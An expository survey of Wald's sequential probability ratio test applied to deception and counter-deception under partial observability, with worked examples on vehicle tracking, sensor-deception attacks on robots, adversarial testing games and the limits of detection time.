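# Deception and counter-deception under partial observability as sequential hypothesis testing

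## Background: hidden states, rival explanations and Wald's sequential test

In sequential hypothesis testing, an analyst weighs the evidence after every observation and stops once it is strong enough to choose between rival explanations. Research on deception under partial observability studies such a test in a contest between two agents, where one watches the other and runs the test to infer what it is doing. The watched agent knows about the test and acts to steer the result towards the wrong explanation. The watcher may suspect this, and can change the test or what the watched agent believes about it.

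For example, a watcher might track a delivery truck on a map that shows its position once a minute, with some error. The watcher can't see the truck's speed or the driver's orders, and wants to know whether the truck is on its usual run. If it is a little ahead of where it normally is at this hour, traffic may be light, or the driver may be heading somewhere else. A single position barely helps to distinguish these explanations, but an hour of positions may help a good deal, provided that the watcher knows what the usual run looks like and has a definite idea of what the alternative would look like.

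The watcher is an observer, meaning an agent that tests hypotheses about another agent from incomplete observations. Partial observability means that the observer sees only some function of the state, often with noise. Here the state is the truck's position and speed, and the observer sees only the position. The driver's orders are also hidden, but they are the subject of the hypotheses, whereas the observer would need the speed to interpret the positions properly. Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025) model the same arrangement in *Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems*. Their vehicle has a position and a velocity, both subject to random disturbances, and the observer sees only the path of the position.

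Deception here means action chosen to move another agent's inference toward a false conclusion. A driver can deceive an observer without saying anything untrue, by loitering at an ordinary stop so that a later detour looks like more of the same delay. A flat tyre could produce the same track and mislead the observer in the same way, but that would be noise, because nobody chose it for its effect on the observer. The deceiver usually also has a primary task, such as delivering goods on time, and misleading manoeuvres use up time and fuel that the task needs. Counter-deception is anything the observer does, knowing that a deceiver may be at work, to reduce or undo the effect of deception.

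Hidden information makes deception possible. An observer who could read the orders would have nothing left to infer. If positions were known exactly and the route were perfectly regular, the observer would notice even the smallest departure at once. Noise lets a deliberate deviation pass for an accidental one, at least for a while, and the observer can calculate how long.

### The likelihood ratio and the two kinds of error

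To run a test, the observer has to turn each explanation into a probability distribution over what it might see. The null hypothesis, $H_0$, usually stands for ordinary behaviour, and the alternative, $H_1$, for the rival explanation. Write $f_0(x)$ for the probability (or probability density) of a reading $x$ under $H_0$, and $f_1(x)$ for the same thing under $H_1$. For independent readings $x_1,\dots,x_n$ the likelihood ratio is

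$$\lambda_n=\frac{f_1(x_1)\,f_1(x_2)\cdots f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_1)\,f_0(x_2)\cdots f_0(x_n)}.$$

Taking (natural) logarithms turns the product into a running sum:

$$S_n=\log\lambda_n=\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i,\qquad z_i=\log\frac{f_1(x_i)}{f_0(x_i)}.$$

Each reading adds its own $z_i$, which is positive if the reading is more probable under $H_1$ and negative if it is more probable under $H_0$.

A likelihood ratio of 19 means that the readings are nineteen times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. The odds on $H_1$ itself also depend on the odds before any data came in, which the ratio multiplies. If one truck in a hundred strays from its run, a ratio of 19 raises the probability that this truck has strayed from 1% to about 16%. QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, a lecture on the origins of sequential testing, updates the observer's probability for $H_0$ after each reading and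 derives the stopping points from the losses assigned to mistakes and delay. For a given starting probability, tracking this probability gives the same information as tracking $S_n$, since the logarithm of the current odds on $H_1$ is the logarithm of the starting odds plus $S_n$.

Any rule the observer adopts can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is rejecting $H_0$ when it is true, as when the observer raises an alarm over a truck on its ordinary run. A type II error is failing to reject $H_0$ when it is false. Their probabilities are usually written $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A deceiver may want to cause either error. A driver with something to hide wants a type II error, while a decoy driver wants a type I error to draw attention away from another truck.

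How fast the evidence accumulates depends on how different the two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this: it is the average log-likelihood ratio between two distributions when the first is the true one,

$$D(f_1\|f_0)=\mathbb{E}_1[z_i],\qquad D(f_0\|f_1)=-\mathbb{E}_0[z_i],$$

where the subscript on $\mathbb{E}$ marks which hypothesis is true. Both numbers are positive unless the distributions coincide, and in general they differ from each other. So the sum climbs by $D(f_1\|f_0)$ per reading on average if $H_1$ is true, and falls by $D(f_0\|f_1)$ per reading if $H_0$ is true. Li, Mo and Hao (2019), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors*, treat the smaller of the two, $I$, as the basic unit of a detector's performance. When both error rates equal a very small $\alpha$, the best possible test on a single sensor needs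 about $\log(1/\alpha)/I$ readings on average under the slower hypothesis.

### Wald's test, step by step

An observer could fix the number of readings in advance, collect them all and then look at the ratio. This was the standard advice when the US Navy wanted to compare two projectile designs during the Second World War. Milton Friedman recalled, in an account reprinted by QuantEcon, that a statistician would prescribe a number of paired firings, say 1,000, and two percentages, say 53 and 47. Design A counted as better if it won more than 53% of the rounds and worse if it won fewer than 47%, and anything in between was inconclusive. A Navy captain complained to W. Allen Wallis, Friedman's colleague at the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, that this could be wasteful, because a seasoned ordnance officer would see after a few thousand rounds, or even a few hundred, that there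 was no point in going on. Friedman and Wallis could not solve the problem and described it to Abraham Wald, another member of the group. In *A Review of Sequential Analysis*, Wojton, Medlin and colleagues (2020) report that the captain's question was about the chance that anti-aircraft fire hits an approaching dive bomber, but in both accounts he wanted a rule, fixed beforehand, for when to stop early.

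Wald's answer, from 1943, was the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT). It runs as follows.

1. Before looking at any data, the observer writes down $f_0$ and $f_1$ and chooses the error rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that it can tolerate.
2. It computes an upper threshold $b=\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and a lower threshold $a=\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$.
3. It starts the sum at zero and adds $z_i$ after each reading.
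4. If the sum reaches $b$ or more, the observer stops and accepts $H_1$. If the sum falls to $a$ or less, the observer stops and accepts $H_0$. Otherwise it takes another reading.

Wald's formulas for the thresholds come from two inequalities. On every run that ends at the upper threshold, the data are at least $e^b$ times as probable under $H_1$ as under $H_0$. These runs have total probability $1-\beta$ under $H_1$ and $\alpha$ under $H_0$, so $1-\beta\ge e^b\alpha$. The same reasoning at the lower threshold gives $\beta\le e^a(1-\alpha)$. Both inequalities would be equalities if the sum always landed exactly on a threshold, and treating them as equalities gives Wald's formulas. Usually the last reading carries the sum a little past the threshold. Statisticians call this excess overshoot, and according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the approximation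 that ignores it is close in the standard cases.

### A worked example

Let each reading follow a normal distribution with variance 1, with mean 0 under $H_0$ and mean 0.5 under $H_1$. For the truck, a reading could be the extra distance covered in the last minute compared with the usual run, in units of its ordinary scatter. Dividing one normal density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

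$$z_i=0.5\,x_i-0.125.$$

A reading of 0.25, halfway between the two means, does not change the sum. The average step is $+0.125$ under $H_1$ and $-0.125$ under $H_0$, so the KL divergence is 0.125 in both directions. The standard deviation of a single step is 0.5, four times the size of the average step, so one reading provides little evidence. If the observer accepts a 5% error rate under each hypothesis, the thresholds are $\pm\log 19$, or about $\pm 2.94$.

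Here is one short run, with invented readings.

| Reading | $x_i$ | $z_i$ | Sum $S_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −0.325 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.675 | 0.675 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.025 | 0.700 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 0.475 | 1.175 |
| 6 | −0.7 | −0.475 | 0.700 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 0.925 | 1.625 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 0.275 | 1.900 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 0.625 | 2.525 |
| 10 | 0.1 | −0.075 | 2.450 |
| 11 | 1.4 | 0.575 | 3.025 |

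After two readings the sum is back at its starting value, and the sixth reading cancels all the gains since the fourth. The eleventh takes the sum 0.08 past the threshold of 2.94, so the observer stops and accepts $H_1$.

Eleven readings is fewer than this test takes on average. By Wald's identity, the expected sum at stopping equals the expected number of readings times the average step. If $H_1$ is true, the final sum is about $+2.94$ in 95% of runs and about $-2.94$ in the other 5%, so its mean is about 2.65. Dividing by the average step, 0.125, gives an average of about 21 readings. By symmetry, the average is the same if $H_0$ is true.

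An observer who fixes the number of readings $n$ in advance could accept $H_1$ if their average exceeds 0.25. Holding both error rates at 5% then requires $0.25\sqrt{n}=1.645$, so $n$ is about 43. The sequential test needs roughly half as many readings on average. The figure of 21 ignores overshoot, so the true average is slightly higher. Overshoot also brings the true error rates below 5%, the maximum that the two inequalities above allow in a symmetric case like this one.

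The saving is fairly typical. Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, studied it for a continuous random path with an unknown drift, where overshoot does not arise. With equal error rates, they found a saving of 51% at the 5% level and 58% at the 1% level, and proved that it always lies between 36% and 75%. The upper end is mostly of theoretical interest, since a saving of 74% would require an error rate of about $2\times10^{-40}$. With unequal error rates, the saving under whichever hypothesis takes longer can shrink almost to nothing when both rates are very small. This is a problem for an observer who is much more concerned about false alarms than misses. Both sample sizes grow with the inverse square of the signal-to-noise ratio, so halving the shift in the example from 0.5 to 0.25 would quadruple both the 21 and the 43.

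These are averages, and a single run can easily last longer than 43 readings. Very long runs are rare, though, if the readings come from $f_0$ or $f_1$. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) include a proof that, in that case, the chance of the test still running after $n$ readings shrinks at least geometrically in $n$.

### What the optimality theorem covers

Wald conjectured in 1943 that his test was the best possible, and according to MacTutor's *Abraham Wald*, he and Jacob Wolfowitz proved it five years later. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, showed that any other test of the same two hypotheses whose error probabilities are no larger than an SPRT's needs at least as many readings on average, whether $H_0$ or $H_1$ is true. Such a test can't be faster on average under one hypothesis even if it is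 slower under the other, and the MIT notes accordingly describe the property as "unexpectedly strong".

An observer facing a deceiver will struggle to meet the theorem's conditions. Both hypotheses must be fully specified distributions, but "the truck is on its way somewhere else" covers a whole family of distributions, one for each place the truck might be going and each way of getting there. The observer can pick one member of the family to represent the rest and test against that, but according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, the test's optimality does not carry over to the other members. If the true parameter value lies between the two being tested, the test can even need more readings on average than a fixed-size test would.

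The readings also have to be independent and identically distributed, meaning that each comes from the same distribution regardless of what came before. Successive positions of a moving vehicle do not meet this condition. The error bounds still hold for dependent data if the observer can correctly compute the likelihood ratio of the whole run, because the argument for the thresholds used only that ratio. But the formula for the average number of readings fails, and the 1948 proof no longer applies. Zhou and colleagues justify their choice of the SPRT by calling it the most powerful sequential test. In their model, however, the vehicle's extra motion under $H_1$ depends on its current position, so the evidence comes in at a varying rate and the classical theorem does not cover the case. The SPRT is still a reasonable choice there, but the theorem alone does not show that it is the best one.

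The test also assumes that the data come from $f_0$ or from $f_1$, and that the source does not react to the test. This was so natural in gunnery that nobody needed to state it. The 5% error rates in the example are guaranteed only for readings with mean 0 or mean 0.5. If a driver who knows the thresholds arranges for readings of some third kind, the guarantee no longer applies.

### From gunnery to deceivers

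The military saw the value of the test early. According to a passage of Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) quoted by Wojton and colleagues, the National Defense Research Committee wanted to keep the results from the enemy for a time. The concern was that the enemy might use the method. Later papers on adversarial testing deal with an enemy who tries to defeat the test, and they tend to assume that this enemy knows a great deal. Li and colleagues, for instance, assume that the attacker knows the true hypothesis, both distributions, and the genuine readings of every sensor it has taken over. They reason that a design that withstands a well-informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one.

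Pan, Li and Tan (2022), in *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game*, trace this work to Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi, who turned the ordinary fixed-size test into a zero-sum game. In their game, a defender must keep the type I error rate below a set level, while an adversary alters a data sequence generated under $H_1$ so that the defender will accept $H_0$. Later authors let the adversary act under both hypotheses. In a variant by Yasodharan and Loiseau, the adversary chooses the data distribution and incurs a penalty that depends on the choice. Zhang and Zou extended that variant to sequential tests. An adversary may benefit as much from preventing a conclusion as from causing a wrong one. In Pan and colleagues' own game, which allows any number of hypotheses, the adversary instead tries to make the test last as long as possible by perturbing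 each sample within a limit that the observer knows.

In most of these games, the adversary tampers with data on their way to the observer. A truck driver usually can't do that. The observer sees the truck's real positions, and the driver can change them only by driving differently, which uses extra fuel or time. Zhou, Ralston and colleagues (2025) study this kind of deceiver in two papers, *Integrating Sequential Hypothesis Testing into Adversarial Games* and a later, fuller treatment with the truck-like vehicle. They subtract a multiple of the expected log-likelihood ratio from the cost function of the deceiver's primary task. Any expected increase in the observer's sum therefore counts as a gain for the deceiver, to be weighed against the fuel and lost time. To the group's knowledge, nobody had previously put a test statistic directly into the cost function of a control problem.

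Barni and Tondi's adversary wants the observer to accept $H_0$ and see nothing unusual, whereas this deceiver wants the observer to reject $H_0$ in favour of a pattern the deceiver has chosen. The log-likelihood ratio in the deceiver's cost depends on the vehicle's velocity as well as its position, so the actual observer, who cannot see the velocity, cannot compute that ratio.

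## Setting up the test: who sees what, which hypotheses, and what evidence can be computed

An observer can easily make the mistake of using a likelihood ratio that includes a velocity only the deceiver can see, because the formula looks the same whoever is meant to use it. To avoid this, the observer can first list, in order, what the state consists of, what each side sees and knows, where deception could enter, and which hypotheses it wants to compare. It can then work out which likelihood ratio it is able to compute.

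### The state and what each side knows

The velocity $V_t$ and position $Y_t$ of the vehicle in Zhou and colleagues' model change according to

$$dV_t=\alpha_t\,dt+\sigma_B\,dB_t,\qquad dY_t=(V_t+\beta_t)\,dt+\sigma_W\,dW_t.$$

Here $dB_t$ and $dW_t$ are independent random shocks with variance $dt$ over a short interval $dt$, and $\sigma_B$ and $\sigma_W$ set their size. The deceiver chooses the acceleration $\alpha_t$ and also $\beta_t$, which shifts the position directly rather than through $V_t$.

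The model has two observers. The envisioned observer is the one the deceiver imagines and plans against. The actual observer knows more because its agents leak the deceiver's plans, and they can also tamper with those plans.

| | Deceiver | Envisioned observer | Actual observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the position | sees it | sees it | sees it |
| Path of the velocity | sees it | does not see it | does not see it |
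| Equations of motion | knows them | knows them | knows them |
| Costs of the primary task | knows them | does not know them | cannot pin them down |
| Rules for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ | chooses them | not assumed to know them | learns their form from agents |
| Pattern of misdirection | adopts it | tests for it | learns it and can alter it |

The deceiver is also uncertain about the observer. *Deception in Optimal Control* (2018) treats the observer's belief as the part of the state that the deceiver never sees. The deceiver starts from a probability distribution over what the observer believes and plans accordingly. If that distribution is wrong, a plan that is optimal under it may achieve little.

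### Where deception can enter

The truck driver deceives through behaviour. A deceiver could instead tamper with the sensors, send false messages or manipulate the other side's expectations. The actual observer in the table uses this last method on the deceiver, by giving it a wrong idea of what the observer is testing for.

*Adversarial Causal Deception Scenarios* (Fritzen, Forney and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes acts that change the state from acts that misrepresent it. Its example is the party game Mafia, in which some players secretly belong to the mafia and one, the Detective, can look up other players' roles. A player who claims to be the Detective changes nobody's role but may well change how the others vote. In the paper's formal model, an agent can investigate a variable, force it to a value, or misrepresent it. Any other agent that then investigates a misrepresented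 variable sees the made-up value.

Each channel of deception disrupts a different part of the observer's calculation. Deceptive behaviour changes how the state moves but leaves the link between state and sensor reading intact. Sensor tampering breaks that link. When the observer receives a message, it must estimate how likely the source is to send it under each hypothesis. Manipulating an agent's expectations leaves the data unchanged but makes the agent test the wrong hypotheses.

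Rahmani, Ghosh and Hasnayeen (2025), in *Optimal sensor deception in stochastic environments with partial observability*, worked out how much damage an attacker can do by altering a robot's sensor readings. The robot crosses a grid without knowing its own position, and a fixed controller picks each move from the latest reading and a small memory. The attacker wants to lead the robot to a decoy goal. Before the robot sets out, the attacker may alter some of the readings, so that the robot receives, say, reading 3 wherever it should have received reading 1. Each alteration uses up part of the attacker's budget.

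For any given alteration, the robot's cell and memory together form a Markov chain (a random process whose next step depends only on its current state), so the chance of reaching the decoy can be found by solving a set of linear equations. Finding the best alteration is much harder, and Rahmani and colleagues proved it NP-hard by showing that it contains the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit). They then wrote the alteration problem as a mixed-integer linear program, with a yes-or-no variable for every possible alteration, and gave it to a standard solver.

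In the main experiment, the robot had to get from one corner of a 5×5 grid to the opposite corner, and the decoy was a hazardous cell in the middle. Each move went in the intended direction with probability 0.8. With unaltered sensor readings, the robot ended up in the hazard with probability 0.085. One altered reading raised this to 0.720, and two raised it to 0.861. A budget of four altered readings raised it to 0.864, and a larger budget did not raise it further.

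These figures apply to a robot that trusts its sensors completely and faces an attacker who knows the controller and the map. The robot never checks whether its readings are consistent with each other. After a false reading it goes the wrong way, and the readings that follow may form a sequence that would be very unlikely with honest sensors. A robot that tracked the likelihood ratio of "altered" to "honest" might detect the attack before reaching the middle of the grid, but Rahmani and colleagues did not model one.

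### Three kinds of hypothesis

The observer may want to compare ordinary behaviour with a stated deviation from it. This is the comparison in Zhou and colleagues' model, where

$$H_0:\ \beta_t=0,\qquad H_1:\ \beta_t=f_c(t)\,Y_t+f_d(t),$$

and the two functions of time $f_c$ and $f_d$ make up the misdirection pattern. They have a good reason for this $H_0$. The primary task rewards keeping to a target velocity and penalises any use of $\beta$, so a driver who cared only about the task would never use it. But the reason depends on the task. If the driver also had to arrive at a particular place, $\beta$ would be useful for honest purposes, and the observer would need a different $H_0$.

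In other cases the question is about the world, such as whether a target is present, and the deceiver corrupts the relevant data. The compromised sensors in Li and colleagues' work are an example. Both hypotheses must then allow for tampering, but the observer is not trying to detect it and can reach the right answer without learning which sensors the attacker controls.

Or the observer may be comparing one goal with another. Savas, Verginis and Topcu (2021), in *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, model an agent that moves between states towards one of several possible goals. According to Rahmani and colleagues' summary, this agent keeps its best possible chance of reaching the true goal and, within that limit, misleads the observer as much as it can. If the observer sees every state $s_t$ and action $a_t$, the likelihood ratio for two goals is

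$$\prod_t \frac{\pi_1(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_k$ is the rule for choosing actions that the observer expects of an agent heading for goal $k$. The probabilities of moving from state to state are the same for both goals, so they cancel. Neither goal is more "ordinary" than the other, and the observer may care equally about both errors.

All of these can be simple hypotheses, meaning that each specifies a single distribution. Zhou and colleagues chose a simple alternative mainly to keep the mathematics tractable, since the likelihood ratio then has an explicit formula and they can still solve the deceiver's problem. They also argue that a perturbation is only meaningful if something constrains its pattern. This makes sense for a deceiver, who wants the observer to reach a particular false conclusion, but it is less convincing for an observer, because the deceiver need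 not use the pattern the observer has specified.

A composite hypothesis covers a family of distributions. In the broadest case, the observer specifies only $H_0$ and treats everything else as the alternative. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests for Perturbed Dynamical Systems* (2009) studies this case for a partially observed linear system. Under $H_0$, the observer can predict the next movement from the path so far, and the prediction error should be pure noise. The test doesn't require a theory of what deception looks like, but it also can't tell a secret detour from an innocent disturbance such as a flat tyre.

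As a compromise, the observer can give each member of the family a weight and average their likelihoods. The average is a single distribution, so the observer can run Wald's test on it. The bound on false alarms still holds, because it depends only on $H_0$. The bound on misses holds only on average over the family, so the test may still be poor at detecting a particular member. This amounts to treating the unknown pattern as another hidden variable, and the calculation is the same as for a hidden state.

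### The likelihood ratio with a hidden state

Suppose that the reading $x_n$ depends on a hidden state $s$. The observer keeps two sets of probabilities for $s$, one for each hypothesis. Write $p_k(s)$ for the probability of $s$ under $H_k$, given the readings so far. The observer first predicts the next reading by averaging over the hidden state:

$$q_k(x_n)=\sum_s p_k(s)\,f_k(x_n\mid s).$$

Once the reading arrives, the observer adds $z_n=\log\,[q_1(x_n)/q_0(x_n)]$ to the running sum. It then uses Bayes' rule to replace each $p_k(s)$ with $p_k(s)f_k(x_n\mid s)/q_k(x_n)$. If the hidden state can change between readings, the observer also adjusts these probabilities for how the state changes under $H_k$.

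In a small example, an agent steps left or right. Under $H_0$, its steps depend on a hidden condition that is on or off with equal probability and never changes. The agent steps right with probability 0.8 if the condition is on and 0.4 if it is off. Under $H_1$, the probability of a right step is always 0.6. For the truck, the condition could be light traffic, and a right step could be a minute in which it gains on its timetable.

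Suppose that the first three steps all go right.

| Step | Chance under $H_0$ that the condition is on | Predicted chance of right, $H_0$ | Predicted chance of right, $H_1$ | Ratio so far, $H_1$ to $H_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The first step gives the observer no evidence about the hypotheses, since its probability is 0.6 under both. But it makes "on" more likely under $H_0$, which raises the predicted probability of a second right step to 0.67, so the second right step counts in favour of $H_0$. If the second step had gone left, the ratio would have been 1.2, in favour of $H_1$.

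Each step on its own has the same distribution under both hypotheses, so an observer who multiplied the probabilities of the individual steps would always get a likelihood ratio of exactly 1. All the evidence is in the correlation between steps, because a right step makes another one more likely under $H_0$ but not under $H_1$. So a deceiver who wants to pass for ordinary can't just go right 60% of the time. It has to draw a condition at random at the start and then behave consistently with it.

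If $H_0$ is true, the evidence for it also builds up faster as the test continues. It averages zero on the first step and about 0.014 on the second, then rises to between 0.08 and 0.09 per step once the observer has effectively learned the condition. Darwin and Kiefer (2022), in *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models*, studied the general case, where a hidden state moves among finitely many values and produces a visible signal at each move. Updating the ratio after each reading takes one vector-matrix multiplication per hypothesis. They proved that the average slope of the log-likelihood ratio converges to a limit, even though the readings depend on one another. If this limit is neither zero nor infinite, it replaces the KL divergence in Wald's formula when the error rates are very small.

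They tried this on two models of sleep that other researchers had fitted to brain recordings from 51 healthy and 51 diseased people, with one reading every 30 seconds. The slope was only about 0.008 per reading. At that rate, a test with 5% error rates would need over 300 readings, or nearly three hours of sleep.

### The same calculation in continuous time

If the observer watches a continuous path $X_t$, the averaging takes a convenient form. Let $h_t^k$ be the drift of the path (its average rate of change) that the observer expects at time $t$ under $H_k$, given everything it has seen so far. Over a short interval, the path changes by an amount $dX_t$ that is close to normal, with mean $h_t^k\,dt$ and variance $\sigma^2dt$. Dividing one normal density by the other, as in the worked example with the truck, and adding up the intervals gives

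$$S_T=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int_0^T (h_t^1-h_t^0)\,dX_t-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\int_0^T\big[(h_t^1)^2-(h_t^0)^2\big]\,dt.$$

So the observer can use the formula for a fully visible drift and replace the hidden part with its conditional mean given the observed path. Zakai (2005), in *On mutual information, likelihood-ratios and estimation error for the additive Gaussian channel*, dates the discovery of this link between likelihood ratios and estimates to the late 1960s. Zakai also gets the same value by averaging the likelihood over every possible hidden path. That method assumes the hidden signal is independent of the observation noise. A driver who steers by the truck's current position violates this assumption, because the noise in the position feeds back into the speed.

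Gaudlitz and Gökalp (2026), in *Parameter estimation in a fully coupled partially observed Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process*, deal with this kind of feedback. They consider a visible component $X$ and a hidden component $Y$:

$$dX_t=(aX_t+\vartheta Y_t)\,dt+dW^X_t,\qquad dY_t=(bX_t+cY_t)\,dt+dW^Y_t.$$

The conditional mean $m_t$ of the hidden component follows

$$dm_t=(c\,m_t+bX_t)\,dt+\gamma_t\vartheta\,\big[dX_t-(aX_t+\vartheta m_t)\,dt\big],$$

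where $\gamma_t$ is the variance of the observer's remaining uncertainty. The first term moves the estimate along in the way the hidden component itself would move. The second corrects it in proportion to the difference between what $X$ did and what the observer expected. The variance doesn't depend on the data at all, so the observer can compute it in advance. With $c=-1$ and $\vartheta=1$ it settles at 0.41, compared with 0.5 if $X$ carried no information about $Y$. In this case, even endless watching leaves most of the uncertainty in place.

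The information an observer loses by not seeing $Y$ depends on how the two components interact. Gaudlitz and Gökalp compared the information about $\vartheta$ in the visible path with the information in both paths together. When $X$ strongly drives $Y$, almost no information is lost, because the observer can reconstruct $Y$ from the visible path. When $\vartheta$ is very large, nearly all the information is lost, because a change in $\vartheta$ looks much like an opposite change in $Y$. If $X$ has no influence on $Y$ ($b=0$), the values $\vartheta$ and $-\vartheta$ produce the same distribution of visible paths, so no test can tell them apart, however long it runs.

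A related result lets the observer predict how much evidence to expect. *Pointwise Relations between Information and Estimation in Gaussian Noise* (2011) recounts that the KL divergence between two distributions of a signal seen through noise of unit variance is half the difference between the squared error of an observer who tracks the signal with the wrong model and that of one who uses the right model. A deceiver therefore provides no evidence as long as the wrong model tracks the hidden signal as well as the right one.

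### Why the observer needs a model of the other controls

The two hypotheses about the vehicle differ only in $\beta$. If the observer sees the velocity, the acceleration $\alpha$ is irrelevant to the test. The probability of each small movement then splits into a factor for $dV_t$ and a factor for $dY_t$. Zhou and colleagues assume the same acceleration rule under both hypotheses, so the factor for $dV_t$ cancels from the likelihood ratio.

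If the velocity is hidden, the observer has to estimate it from the positions, and for this it needs to know how the velocity moves. Suppose that the acceleration rule is linear, $\alpha_t=b_\alpha V_t+c_\alpha Y_t+d_\alpha$. Under $H_1$, the observer's estimate $m_t$ of the velocity follows

$$dm_t=(b_\alpha m_t+c_\alpha Y_t+d_\alpha)\,dt+\frac{\gamma_t}{\sigma_W^2}\big[dY_t-(m_t+f_cY_t+f_d)\,dt\big],$$

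and under $H_0$ the same equation holds without $f_c$ and $f_d$. All three coefficients of the acceleration rule enter both estimates, and they no longer cancel from the ratio.

The effect can be large. Take a deceiver that adds a constant push $u$ to the motion, so that $f_c=0$ and $f_d=u$, and let $b_\alpha=-k$, where $k$ measures how strongly the driver corrects deviations in velocity. An observer who sees the velocity gains evidence at an average rate of $u^2/2\sigma_W^2$ if $H_1$ is true. Solving the two equations for the estimates shows that an observer who sees only positions eventually gains it at that rate multiplied by

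$$\frac{k^2}{k^2+\sigma_B^2/\sigma_W^2}.$$

With equal noise in velocity and position, as in Zhou and colleagues' simulations, the observer keeps 90% of the evidence if $k=3$, half if $k=1$, and about 8% if $k=0.3$. The rest is lost because a steady push looks just like a somewhat higher velocity, which the observer can rule out only if it knows that the driver would have corrected it. The push is easiest to detect when it begins, before the estimate under $H_0$ has adjusted to it.

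Zhou and colleagues cite avoiding explicit state estimation as an advantage of their model. The deceiver can avoid it because it already knows the velocity. An observer running the test on positions must estimate the state, and the envisioned observer in the table lacks the acceleration rule needed to do so. The actual observer could calculate the estimate from the information its agents leak.

The cancellation isn't entirely safe for an observer who sees the full state either. In Zhou and colleagues' solution, a deceiver that gives misdirection some weight, but less than the maximum, generally changes its acceleration as well. An observer who saw the velocity could use that change as further evidence. Zhou and colleagues leave inference from acceleration to future work.

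### Tests compared with partially observable games

One could also model the whole contest as a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), in which several agents act on a shared state, each sees only its own observations, and each chooses a plan with the others' plans in mind. A related single-agent method is belief-space planning, in which the agent treats its probability distribution over the hidden state as the state to plan from. *Controlled diffusion processes* describes this distribution as the correct state for control under partial observation.

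Unlike a fixed test, these models allow the observer to choose where to look next and the deceiver to anticipate that choice. The deceiver can also concentrate its deception when the observer is close to a decision. The modeller doesn't have to specify a misdirection pattern in advance, because solving the model produces the deceiver's behaviour.

These models can require a lot of computation. Rahmani and colleagues' robot can receive eight different readings, so ten readings in a row can form about a billion histories, and a general plan needs an action for each. Their own problem is far smaller because the robot's controller is fixed and the attacker acts only once, but it still took more than 1.6 million variables on a 45×45 grid. Fritzen and colleagues let every agent investigate, intervene and misinform, and report that their search tree grows exponentially with the number of actions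 and agents.

One reason Zhou and colleagues give for preferring a test is that POSG methods need belief updates in real time, which they consider too computationally demanding for many adversarial applications. I think the demanding part is planning for every belief that might arise, since a single update need not take much computation.

An observer that tests for a hidden state must also update its beliefs, once per hypothesis. In the linear model, each update takes very little computation because it involves one mean and a variance computed in advance. Nonlinear models generally have no such closed formula, as Gaudlitz and Gökalp point out, so the test also requires a lot of computation.

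Another of their reasons is that work on POSGs relies heavily on numerical methods and often lacks rigorous guarantees. This is out of date for two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *ε-Optimally Solving Two-Player Zero-Sum POSGs* (2025) and *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) both deal with solutions within a chosen margin ε of the optimum, and *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) also covers this class of games. Zhou and colleagues' own model needs numerical methods too. They solve the deceiver's problem up to a system of ordinary differential equations, but must search numerically for the observer's best response.

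Their remaining objection, that POSG methods typically assume a zero-sum game, is stronger. A driver who burns extra fuel on a detour loses something the observer doesn't gain, so the contest over the truck is not zero-sum, and guarantees for zero-sum games do not apply. Fritzen and colleagues allow agents with differing aims, but so far they have only outlined a search procedure. For a deceiver with a task of its own, a sequential test is more workable at present, as long as the observer can specify what it is testing for.

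## Knowing what the test can catch: small deviations, wrong alternatives and tests that never stop

An observer who has specified both hypotheses and can compute their likelihood ratio may still miss a deviation, either because it is too small to detect in the time available or because it looks more like $H_0$ than like the $H_1$ that the observer specified. Both the observer and a deceiver who knows the test can work out these limits before the test begins.

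### How long detection takes

Under $H_1$, the average number of readings needed to reach the upper threshold $b$ is roughly the threshold divided by the average evidence per reading:

$$\mathbb{E}_1[n]\approx\frac{b}{D(f_1\|f_0)}.$$

*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) gives this as the limit for very high thresholds. With 5% error rates, runs that end at the wrong threshold lower the average slightly, so the worked example took about 21 readings rather than 24.

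The observer sets the threshold, and making it stricter lengthens the test relatively little. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5% adds about 2.3 to $b$, so the test takes less than twice as long. The deceiver controls the divergence $D$ and gains more from small changes. For readings with variance 1, shifting the mean by $u$ gives $D=u^2/2$, which leads to the inverse-square law in the worked example.

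The same square law applies to an agent who deviates only some of the time. Suppose that it follows its ordinary rule $p$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and some other rule $p'$ with probability $\varepsilon$. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems*, show that for small $\varepsilon$ the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\sum_a\frac{(p'(a)-p(a))^2}{p(a)}.$$

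They checked this in a simulated soccer game on a 5×4 grid. An attacker sometimes switched to a timid strategy, which cut its chance of moving towards the goal by 90%. As $\varepsilon$ varied from 0.05 to 0.5, the average detection time followed $1/\varepsilon^2$. This confirms only the shape of the curve, because they scaled the prediction to match the result at 0.5.

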